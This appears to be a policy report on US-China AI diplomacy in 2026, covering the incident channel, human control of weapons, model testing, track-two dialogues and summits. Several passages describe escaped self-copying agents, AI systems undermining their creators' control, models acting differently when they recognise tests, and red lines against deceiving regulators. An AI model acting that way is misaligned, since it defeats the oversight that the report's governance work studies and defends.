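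With the original numbers, if no warning comes, the probability of an accident falls to about 18 per cent (odds of 0.2 to 0.9). Silence therefore looks more suspicious once both sides expect the channel to work. This is dangerous if the Americans are silent only because nobody has noticed the escape. OpenAI and security researchers described the July attack on Hugging Face only in late August, and The Jerusalem Post wrote of the risk that swarms could act for months without humans noticing. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that Chinese officials who found an unexplained American agent in a bank's network could ask about it before treating silence as evidence of an attack.

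### A missile or a pathogen

Commentators often compare the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Yang argues that this is the wrong model for most AI risks. Nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, which keep them in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread through markets and downloads. Yang therefore proposes treating AI risk like a pathogen. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the text processed for users in what OpenRouter calls the Global South.

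The closest arrangement for pathogens is the International Health Regulations of 2005, under which countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks.

| | Washington–Moscow hotline | Disease notification | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two governments | Nearly all states | Two governments |
| What triggers a message | A leader's decision; since a 1971 agreement, also an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and a risk of war | An event that meets at least two of four criteria, such as serious effects on health and a risk of international spread | An "SI" or "AI" incident, which nobody has defined in public |
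| Deadline | Immediate notice of such an incident | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event | None published |
| Who receives it | The other government | The WHO, which can ask for more information and alert other countries | For now, apparently Bessent or He |

The comparison with disease fits the worked example because an escaped agent can copy itself and reach many countries, and because early notice lets others protect themselves even if they had nothing to do with the cause. The health regulations also settle the questions that the September agreement left open. Each country names an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and officials apply written criteria instead of relying on a minister's judgement.

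However, unlike a virus, an AI agent may be acting on someone's behalf. If one attacks a foreign bank, the victim's government will ask who sent it and might retaliate before anyone has finished an assessment, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would be far too slow. The same is true if a military system reports an attack that is not happening. In such cases the main danger is that a rival will make a mistaken decision, which is what the 1963 hotline was meant to prevent. Written rules do not guarantee candour either, as the long dispute over how promptly China shared information about COVID-19 showed.

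Yang's argument is therefore right about misuse and escaped agents, which would probably account for most incidents, but it is weaker for military incidents. The two governments may make separate arrangements for the two kinds of incident. In September their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes separates this agreement from the AI channel and does not mention AI in connection with it.

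Disease notification also depends on an international body that links the reporting country to the countries at risk. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not include such a body, and it would not have helped Germany when OpenAI's agents took over the website there. The current US government is unlikely to want an international body for AI. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported by Stan). The United States also left the WHO in January 2026.

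### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have twice discussed human control of weapons at presidential level, with quite different results.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
| What humans must do | Keep control of the decision | Be "involved" |
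| Source | Statements by both governments | A television interview with Bessent |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | None found by 5 December 2026 |

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the word "control" means that a machine may not make that decision. Systems that detect missiles or advise commanders can still use AI.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement but requires less. In the interview that AsiaOne quoted, Bessent gave a third description of the agreement: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approves a campaign is involved in its launch even if drones then choose their own targets, and so is an officer who has ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation. Neither would necessarily have control in the sense of the 2024 statement. Bessent also left unclear whether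 "major" operations include defensive ones, such as shooting down incoming missiles faster than a person could react.

China has not confirmed the understanding in any known statement, and it has not denied Bessent's account. According to Xinhua, Xi called for human control at the Shenzhen meeting. This could have covered weapons, among other things, but he had used similar language about AI in general at the White House in September.

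On 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Sputnik published the remark in Chinese translation, so the exact wording is uncertain. If the report is accurate, Trump claimed a broader agreement than Bessent did, and one that would be hard to reconcile with his own rejection of global rules in Shenzhen. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

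At present neither government can check whether the other keeps to the 2024 statement or the 2026 understanding. They can use satellites to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a person or a program decided to fire. Inspectors would need access to command systems that are among the most secret in either country. Even if they found a console with a button for a human, they might not know how closely the officer follows the computer's advice. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left.

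The lack of verification matters less for nuclear weapons, because leaders have a strong reason to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war whatever their rival does. In conventional warfare, a drone that does not wait for permission can react faster than one that does. Governments at war would probably be more tempted to break a promise about "major military actions", so verification would be more useful there. The two governments could start by explaining to each other which decisions they reserve for humans and at what rank. This would show whether they mean the same thing by "involved", though it would prove little about what either would do in a crisis.

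### Non-state actors and cyberattacks

Both governments say they want to prevent the misuse of AI. At the White House in September, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent people from abusing the technology, according to Xinhua. American officials worry more specifically about cyberattacks that use AI and about a future Chinese model that could match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

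Before the New York session, the United States suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to a single unnamed source cited by The Jerusalem Post. The source cautioned that the agenda was still changing. Neither government has publicly indicated that China accepted the idea.

American and Chinese companies could cooperate against hackers without much help from governments. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for users who try to break into other people's systems, close their accounts, and pass on the addresses and techniques they used to other companies. That way, a criminal whom Anthropic has blocked cannot simply continue with DeepSeek. Companies would need a common format for these reports, a contact at each firm, and some assurance that cooperating would not break privacy or competition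 law.

Information about software flaws would be much harder to share. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese AI company could therefore break the law by telling an American rival about a flaw that its model had found in a third company's software. An American company would have to assume that the Chinese state might learn of anything it shared.

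Even with full cooperation, companies can monitor only the models they run themselves, not the copies that users have downloaded. Closed models are also easier to withdraw. In 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Nobody could disable the downloaded copies of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US government was considering limits on American firms' use of Kimi K3 instead, but those limits would not stop criminals from using it.

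A serious effort to keep powerful models from non-state actors would require more of China than of the United States, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Chinese officials could cite the Hugging Face attack in response to such demands. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team turned to an open Chinese model only after the safeguards of closed American models had blocked its work (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His example shows that defenders can need open models too, but not that every model is safe to publish. The case for withholding weights is strongest where publishing them would help attackers more than defenders, as it might with biological weapons.

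Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. China and the United States have both joined the treaty that already bans the weapons, so they would give up little by accepting the new ban. But it would have little effect unless they also agreed on what developers must do to enforce it. Neither China's list of outcomes from September nor what the United States has published about the dialogue mentions biological weapons.

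Companies have also struggled to cooperate on safety within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in San Francisco could not quite reach that agreement, self-policing between American and Chinese companies will probably need a push from their governments.

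### Testing models before release

In his November speech, Bessent proposed exchanging "best practices" for testing and holding exchanges on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. He was stating what the Americans expected, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later did not mention testing.

The result of a safety test can depend on how many attempts the tester makes. If a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in one attempt out of twenty, a tester who asks once will see a refusal or a failure 95 per cent of the time and may conclude that the model is safe. A tester who tries 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting useful help at least once. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about the danger of the same model because they allowed different numbers of attempts. If American and Chinese testers told each other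 how many attempts they make and which tools they give the model, they could compare results without revealing any of their questions.

Knowledge of how to test a model for safety can also help a developer build a more capable one. Letting a model try many times and keeping the best answer can improve its performance, and developers can train on the successful answers. A detailed set of test questions is even more useful to a rival, because it shows which skills an expert considers important for an attack and gives engineers something to train on. Methods for finding a model's failures carry a similar risk, since fixing those failures also makes the model a better product.

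The risk depends on what the two sides exchange. They could safely compare lists of the dangers they test for, the number of attempts they allow and the results that would make them delay a release. Under Singer's limits, neither side would share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data. Other information is harder to judge, such as the results for a named model, which would reassure a rival about its safety but also reveal how capable it is. American and Chinese officials would gain most from starting with the number of attempts and the thresholds for delay, because poor practice in these areas can make a dangerous model look harmless. Leading developers already know that repeated attempts matter, so the exchange would reveal little.

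Exchanging methods would still not oblige anyone to use them. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that incident reports only help after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri sees the obstacle as an idea that has become official policy in the United States. Trump's public position leaves little room for such duties. According to Roytburg, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department, on the morning of the White House summit. Prosecutors can punish people who misuse a model, but they usually act after the harm and may be unable to reach a criminal abroad.

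### Disputed terms and excluded subjects

As of early December, the two governments had not published a shared definition of the technology they are discussing. In July, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first session to produce "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", the Washington Examiner reported.

The choice of definition would affect the two countries differently. A definition could be based on the computing power used to train a model, as in the European Union, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risks. That number is relatively easy to check, but using it would favour developers who can do more with fewer chips, as Chinese companies have had to do under US export controls. A definition based on what a model can do would be fairer and would fit the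 danger better, but the two sides would first have to agree on pre-release tests.

The term "super intelligence" leaves the scope of the agreed channel for "SI incidents" unclear. Under the researchers' definition, there would be no incidents to report today, but the White House uses the term for AI in general, which could include a faulty chatbot. When a reporter asked about the term, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson replied only that China valued the American position and respected the American wording, and that all parties could continue to discuss the matter and seek consensus, according to Xinhua.

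Distillation is another source of conflict. It means training a model on the output of a stronger one, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. In June Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Lim and Kok reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and that China called the accusation groundless.

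The Americans wanted to raise distillation in the talks, according to the unnamed source in The Jerusalem Post. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thought distillation and the use of AI in weapons would have to wait for later meetings. The dispute over distillation also makes other agenda items harder to discuss. Washington would like leading Chinese companies to share information about attackers with their American competitors, but accuses several of them of stealing from those competitors. Exchanges on testing would also have to exclude large collections of a model's answers, because a rival could use them for distillation.

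China's main grievance is the restriction on chips. On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in China Economic Net, more directly criticised "technology and trade barriers". It also proposed subjects for the dialogue, including limits on how people use AI, control of AI systems and the handling of sudden dangers. These overlap with the American list, so the agenda may be less of an obstacle than the disputes around it.

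Neither government has publicly proposed a joint limit on how fast companies develop more powerful models. Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI as it was, and that this was China's position too. Xi did not endorse that claim when he spoke beside Trump a few hours later, but he called only for human control, not for a slower pace. The two governments are discussing how to manage accidents and misuse while the race to develop more powerful models continues.

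The presidents' agenda also includes Taiwan. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warned shortly before turning to AI that the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid large swings in the relationship. He did not make either issue depend on the other, but the incident channel would matter most in a crisis over Taiwan, when either side might also be most tempted to stop answering it.

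## Unofficial dialogues among scientists and policy experts

American and Chinese experts kept meeting in track two dialogues during the 28 months without official talks. Two series have the fullest public records. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), computer scientists and policy experts discuss extreme risks and publish a joint statement after each meeting. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing covers AI in national security. Its members, mostly security scholars and former officials, publish much less.

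### How a dialogue works

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a July 2019 forum in Beijing, where Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI. Brookings then asked the center's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue. They held the first round that October, as CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

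Private donors fund these dialogues. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, have paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises IDAIS, takes no money from AI companies, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. However, employees of AI companies attend, and some have signed the statements.

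The convenors choose the participants. Brookings and Tsinghua keep their teams fairly stable so that members get to know each other. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, has led the American side. Tsinghua's CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, who may not attend every round but meet among themselves between rounds.

For the first few years the two teams published nothing about their talks. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said this took the pressure off the conversations. He also valued the dinners and side conversations, because the relationships formed there helped the teams when the pandemic forced them to meet online. Most in-person rounds have taken place in third countries, including one in Munich in February 2024. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that such venues remain essential. American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances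 to meet, and some worry that taking part could make later travel harder.

Secrecy rules do not remove every risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the US think tank IAPS, notes that experts who discuss what AI can do in an attack may reveal more about their country's capabilities than their government would like.

IDAIS participants write their joint statement during the meeting. In Beijing and Venice, they spent the first day on technical and policy discussions, turned the results into a statement, and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second day. Everyone who signs has to accept the wording, which encourages compromise. Brookings and Tsinghua often avoid the need to agree on wording by publishing the two sides' views next to each other.

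### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first IDAIS meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

| Meeting | Organisers | Notable signatories | Main demands |
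|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | The four convenors; Max Tegmark | Registration and audits of powerful models; shutdown of any that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum | Geoffrey Hinton; the heads of Zhipu AI and of research at ByteDance | Five specific red lines, with the burden of proof on developers |
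| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency preparedness, safety cases and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister | Safety assurance, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe |
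| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four convenors | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors |

The 19 signatories at Oxford wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. Developers would have to show regulators that a system would not cross certain red lines, and any system that crossed them would have to be shut down along with all its copies. The full text, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), does not define the red lines or explain how a government could find and stop copies on private computers. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

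Five months later in Beijing, the scientists said what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that:

- can make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people expressly agree and take part;
- acts to gain undue power or influence;
- gives anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
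- can carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on deception supports the rest, because a test is of little use if the system can hide what it would do. Several rules are strict because they concern what a system is able to do. A developer would have to show that a model could not copy itself, not merely that it had never done so. The signatories suggested demonstrating this through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, but testers can easily miss an ability that appears only under unusual conditions. As an incentive, countries would lose access to global markets unless an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. This penalty would need the support of the United States and China, the countries it would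 most affect.

In Venice the group discussed the institutions and evidence needed to make red lines workable. Gardels reproduced the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that a model would reach before it crossed a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. The scientists asked for this because tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.

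To prepare for emergencies, the Venice group wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities. States would agree on minimum precautions, such as registering models, while experts and authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. The group also called for research into ways to check claims by developers and states, for example with independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about the risks. The criticism is fair for the Venice text alone, but the statement relied on the list from Beijing.

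By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists no longer treated loss of control mainly as a future problem. They wrote that some existing systems "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, noted in its *Special Edition* a greater sense of urgency than in the earlier statements. The Shanghai group also framed its red lines as actions that AI must never take. Outsiders can check an action more easily than a hidden ability, but once the AI has acted, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

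The London meeting shifted the focus mainly to people who misuse AI. In its statement, printed in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very limited resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these levels into a legal compact. Defenders would get early access so that they could repair weaknesses first. To guard against biological attacks, the scientists proposed filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

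The London signatories dropped the older demands for a third of research budgets and for a new international body, and mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. They asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and to share information about threats. Governments could do much of this without a treaty, which makes the London programme more realistic than the one from Beijing. It is also less ambitious, since it would do little to stop a developer from building a system that escapes control. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists London as the fifth meeting, and there appears to have been no sixth by early December.

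### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Before their first rounds of dialogue, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged memos on how each side understood various topics, including how AI systems fail. Meserole considered the memos on failure among the most useful. If each country believes that the other does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead, both have a reason to cut corners. Evidence that Chinese experts understood the dangers made it harder to argue in Washington that caution was pointless.

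The teams then worked on terminology, encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of discussion. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six AI terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared definitions that American and Chinese government agencies had already published, without trying to agree on a single definition of each term. Dong Ting, a Chinese member, said that with "meaningful human control", for example, the aim was to find out why the two sides understood the phrase differently.

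This work is slow, but it matters because some terms in the official talks are disputed. A glossary would help only if negotiators used it, and neither government has said that its negotiators do.

The dialogues also used war games and scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution started with short hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one type of scenario, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional conflict, and the players have to prevent escalation. Schneider did not say which country had made the mistake, so the players could discuss a shared danger without defending their own governments, and could talk about subjects as sensitive as nuclear weapons. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. A real crisis would be harder, because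 officials would know whose weapon had failed and might suspect that the failure was deliberate.

Members of both delegations later published a joint set of essays on military crises. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: a failure or a decision starts it, the AI system acts, the action has effects, and the harmed state responds. Governments could decide which dangers to tackle first by multiplying each event's probability by its seriousness, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers the latter, while also watching for less mature technologies that might advance suddenly.

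Kahl added a list of eight possible measures, including a shared classification of incidents, standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system does something unintended, and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. He also explained that agreements would be hard to verify because the same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and an observer usually cannot tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not.

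By June 2026, the dialogue had completed 14 rounds and the teams had issued three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden advances. Xiao said in 2025 that tensions between the two countries had limited the results, and that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

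### Carnegie and Concordia AI

Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, also connect experts from the two countries. Singer convenes track two dialogues for Carnegie. Concordia AI runs a safety forum at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, and took part in the Shanghai round of IDAIS.

In July 2025 both organisations helped run a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination, with two groups from Oxford and two Tsinghua centres, one of them CISS. People from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations met under the Chatham House Rule, so little is known about what they said. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel that dealt with a similar subject.

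At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposed that officials use the dialogue for technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither country would have to accept binding limits first. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of which might already be public.

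### Evidence of influence

Several official steps resemble proposals that experts had discussed earlier. In each case, there is another plausible explanation.

| Unofficial step | Later official step | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford scientists call for international coordination, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Only a day separated the two texts |
| Brookings and Tsinghua publish a shared view that humans must decide on nuclear use, spring 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm the principle, November 2024 | The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022 |
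| IDAIS meets in Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | There was almost no time to change the plan |
| Workshop on crisis coordination, July 2025 | US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Hotlines are an old idea, and serious AI incidents occurred in 2026 |
| London scientists warn of attacks by non-state actors, April 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to open a dialogue, May 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos gave scientists and officials the same reason to worry |

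The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) includes shared testing platforms and exchanges of information about threats. These ideas also interest the IDAIS scientists, but they were already common among AI safety experts.

Some proposals from unofficial groups are likely to match later government policy by chance, because the groups make so many. The Venice statement alone contains more than ten. If each of ten proposals independently had a 10 per cent chance of becoming policy for reasons unrelated to the statement, the probability that governments would adopt at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

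The nuclear statement is the best candidate for a case in which the dialogue influenced policy. In January 2025 Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on. Forrest gave the glossary some of the credit. But both had an interest in the dialogue's success, and neither explained how the idea had reached the presidents. The dialogue may have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts would accept the principle. Confirming this would require testimony from the officials who negotiated the statement, or documents that trace its wording to the dialogue.

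The failure of the one-day Geneva talks counts against any strong claim about the influence of unofficial dialogues, because the two governments arrived with different expectations after five years of such discussions. Shortly before the talks, Brookings and Tsinghua members had publicly suggested subjects for the governments to discuss, including military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Tsinghua participants wrote in China-US Focus that unofficial dialogues had laid an "important foundation" for official ones. But Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation for the mismatch between the two agendas.

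The evidence that the scientists reached officials is much stronger than the evidence that they changed officials' minds. Senior Chinese officials met the IDAIS group in Beijing in 2024 and, according to the organisers, responded enthusiastically. The Financial Times interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. In July 2025 Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts do not name the risks discussed. IDAIS has never met in the United States, and its organisers have not described similar meetings with senior American officials.

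The clearest trace of IDAIS ideas may be a framework for managing severe AI risks that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, and a related technical report describes tests of 18 models against them. The terms resemble those of the Beijing and Venice statements, and two of the lab's researchers had signed the Venice one. This does not prove that IDAIS influenced the framework, because American companies had already published policies with similar thresholds. But the ideas could have reached the lab through those two researchers, whereas most of the official cases have no known route.

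### Authority, independence and the same faces

Sceptics in government often point out that track two participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. David Edelman, a former US official on the Brookings team, accepts this and considers it useful. He said experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials also have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question.

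Edelman's defence is convincing where governments lack ideas or technical knowledge, but weaker where they know what they could do and do not want to do it. Xiao herself describes the main obstacles to progress in official talks as political rather than technical. Chan argues that official dialogue matters because it shows that the Chinese leadership approves of the discussion. Sun suggests that unofficial groups could work out how to extend human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems before governments negotiate about it.

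Another objection is that the Chinese participants may not be independent. Some have held high office, and many work for institutions that depend on the state. A Chinese official confirmed in 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which includes several of these institutions, had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing probably supported the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Chinese experts may therefore sign statements on safety because their government wants to appear cooperative, and their signatures are weak evidence of what it would accept.

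Those connections also give the Chinese experts a way to reach decision-makers, and the American teams include former officials for the same reason. The Chinese signatories sometimes depart from official policy. In Beijing, several supported making international audits a condition of access to global markets, a policy China has not adopted. Concordia AI, in its review of Chinese expert opinion, says that such opinion helps shape the debate but does not represent official policy. American officials should therefore treat agreement with these experts as a sign that a proposal can be discussed in China, but not as an offer from the Chinese government.

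The dialogues also tend to involve the same people. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang attended both the first and the fifth IDAIS meetings. Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse of Concordia AI have signed IDAIS statements and NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Tian Tian, head of the Chinese company RealAI, signed the Beijing red lines and is listed as a participant in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The Berggruen Institute has funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and hosted IDAIS. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord of Oxford University found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing. This was partly because the organisers had invited people who already took extreme risks seriously.

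Familiarity among participants helps, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams needed years to become comfortable with sensitive scenarios. But people who already agree cannot show whether a proposal would survive opposition from an army or a company that stands to lose from it. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, called for a broader range of participants. A stable core group could keep the trust it has built and invite different specialists for each subject. For example, answering Sheehan's question about how to build test environments that can contain advanced models requires engineers who have seen such an environment fail.

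## Summits and United Nations forums

Most governments take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, and few of their experts join the unofficial dialogues. These governments discuss AI at invitation-only summits hosted by one country, and at the United Nations, where every member state has a seat. These meetings have led to a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and many declarations, but not to any binding limit on frontier models.

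### How a meeting of many states works

In bilateral talks, either government can keep a subject off the agenda by refusing to discuss it. At a summit, the host has more influence than any guest. It chooses the theme, decides whom to invite and writes the first draft of the declaration. Officials from the other governments then propose changes, mostly before their leaders arrive. A government that dislikes the result can refuse to sign without stopping the others from signing. But hosts want a long list of signatories, so they often soften the wording so that an important government will sign.

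Seeking every government's signature tends to produce vague texts, because a strict promise is less likely to win unanimous support as more governments take part. Suppose each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a strict promise, such as delaying the release of dangerous models. Two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, but all 28 countries that signed the first summit's declaration would accept it only about 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁸). Real governments influence each other, so the drop would be less steep, but a host who wants everyone to sign still has a strong reason to leave the promise out.

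A summit declaration is a political promise that no court can enforce, no parliament has to approve, and the next government can ignore. UN General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI do not bind states either, but the Assembly can create new bodies by majority vote, even if a major power objects. Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but states do not have to apply it to national security.

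### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Four AI summits took place between 2023 and early 2026, and Switzerland is to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The first summit was entirely about safety, which had become a minor topic by the fourth.

| Summit | Theme the host chose | Place of safety | Main text and signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | The whole agenda | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
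| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three themes | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest | Part of one theme out of five | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
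| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact" on people, planet and progress | One of seven working groups | New Delhi Declaration: nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

The British government limited the Bletchley summit to the most capable models. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its signatories made general promises to study the risks together and base their policies on them. China, which Britain had invited despite objections at home, also signed. The practical work began among a few allies. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States also announced the first two AI safety institutes.

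The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each was to publish a framework for this before the Paris summit. Most of the large American developers did so, some only days before the deadline, but several other signatories missed it. The companies judge for themselves whether they have kept the promise.

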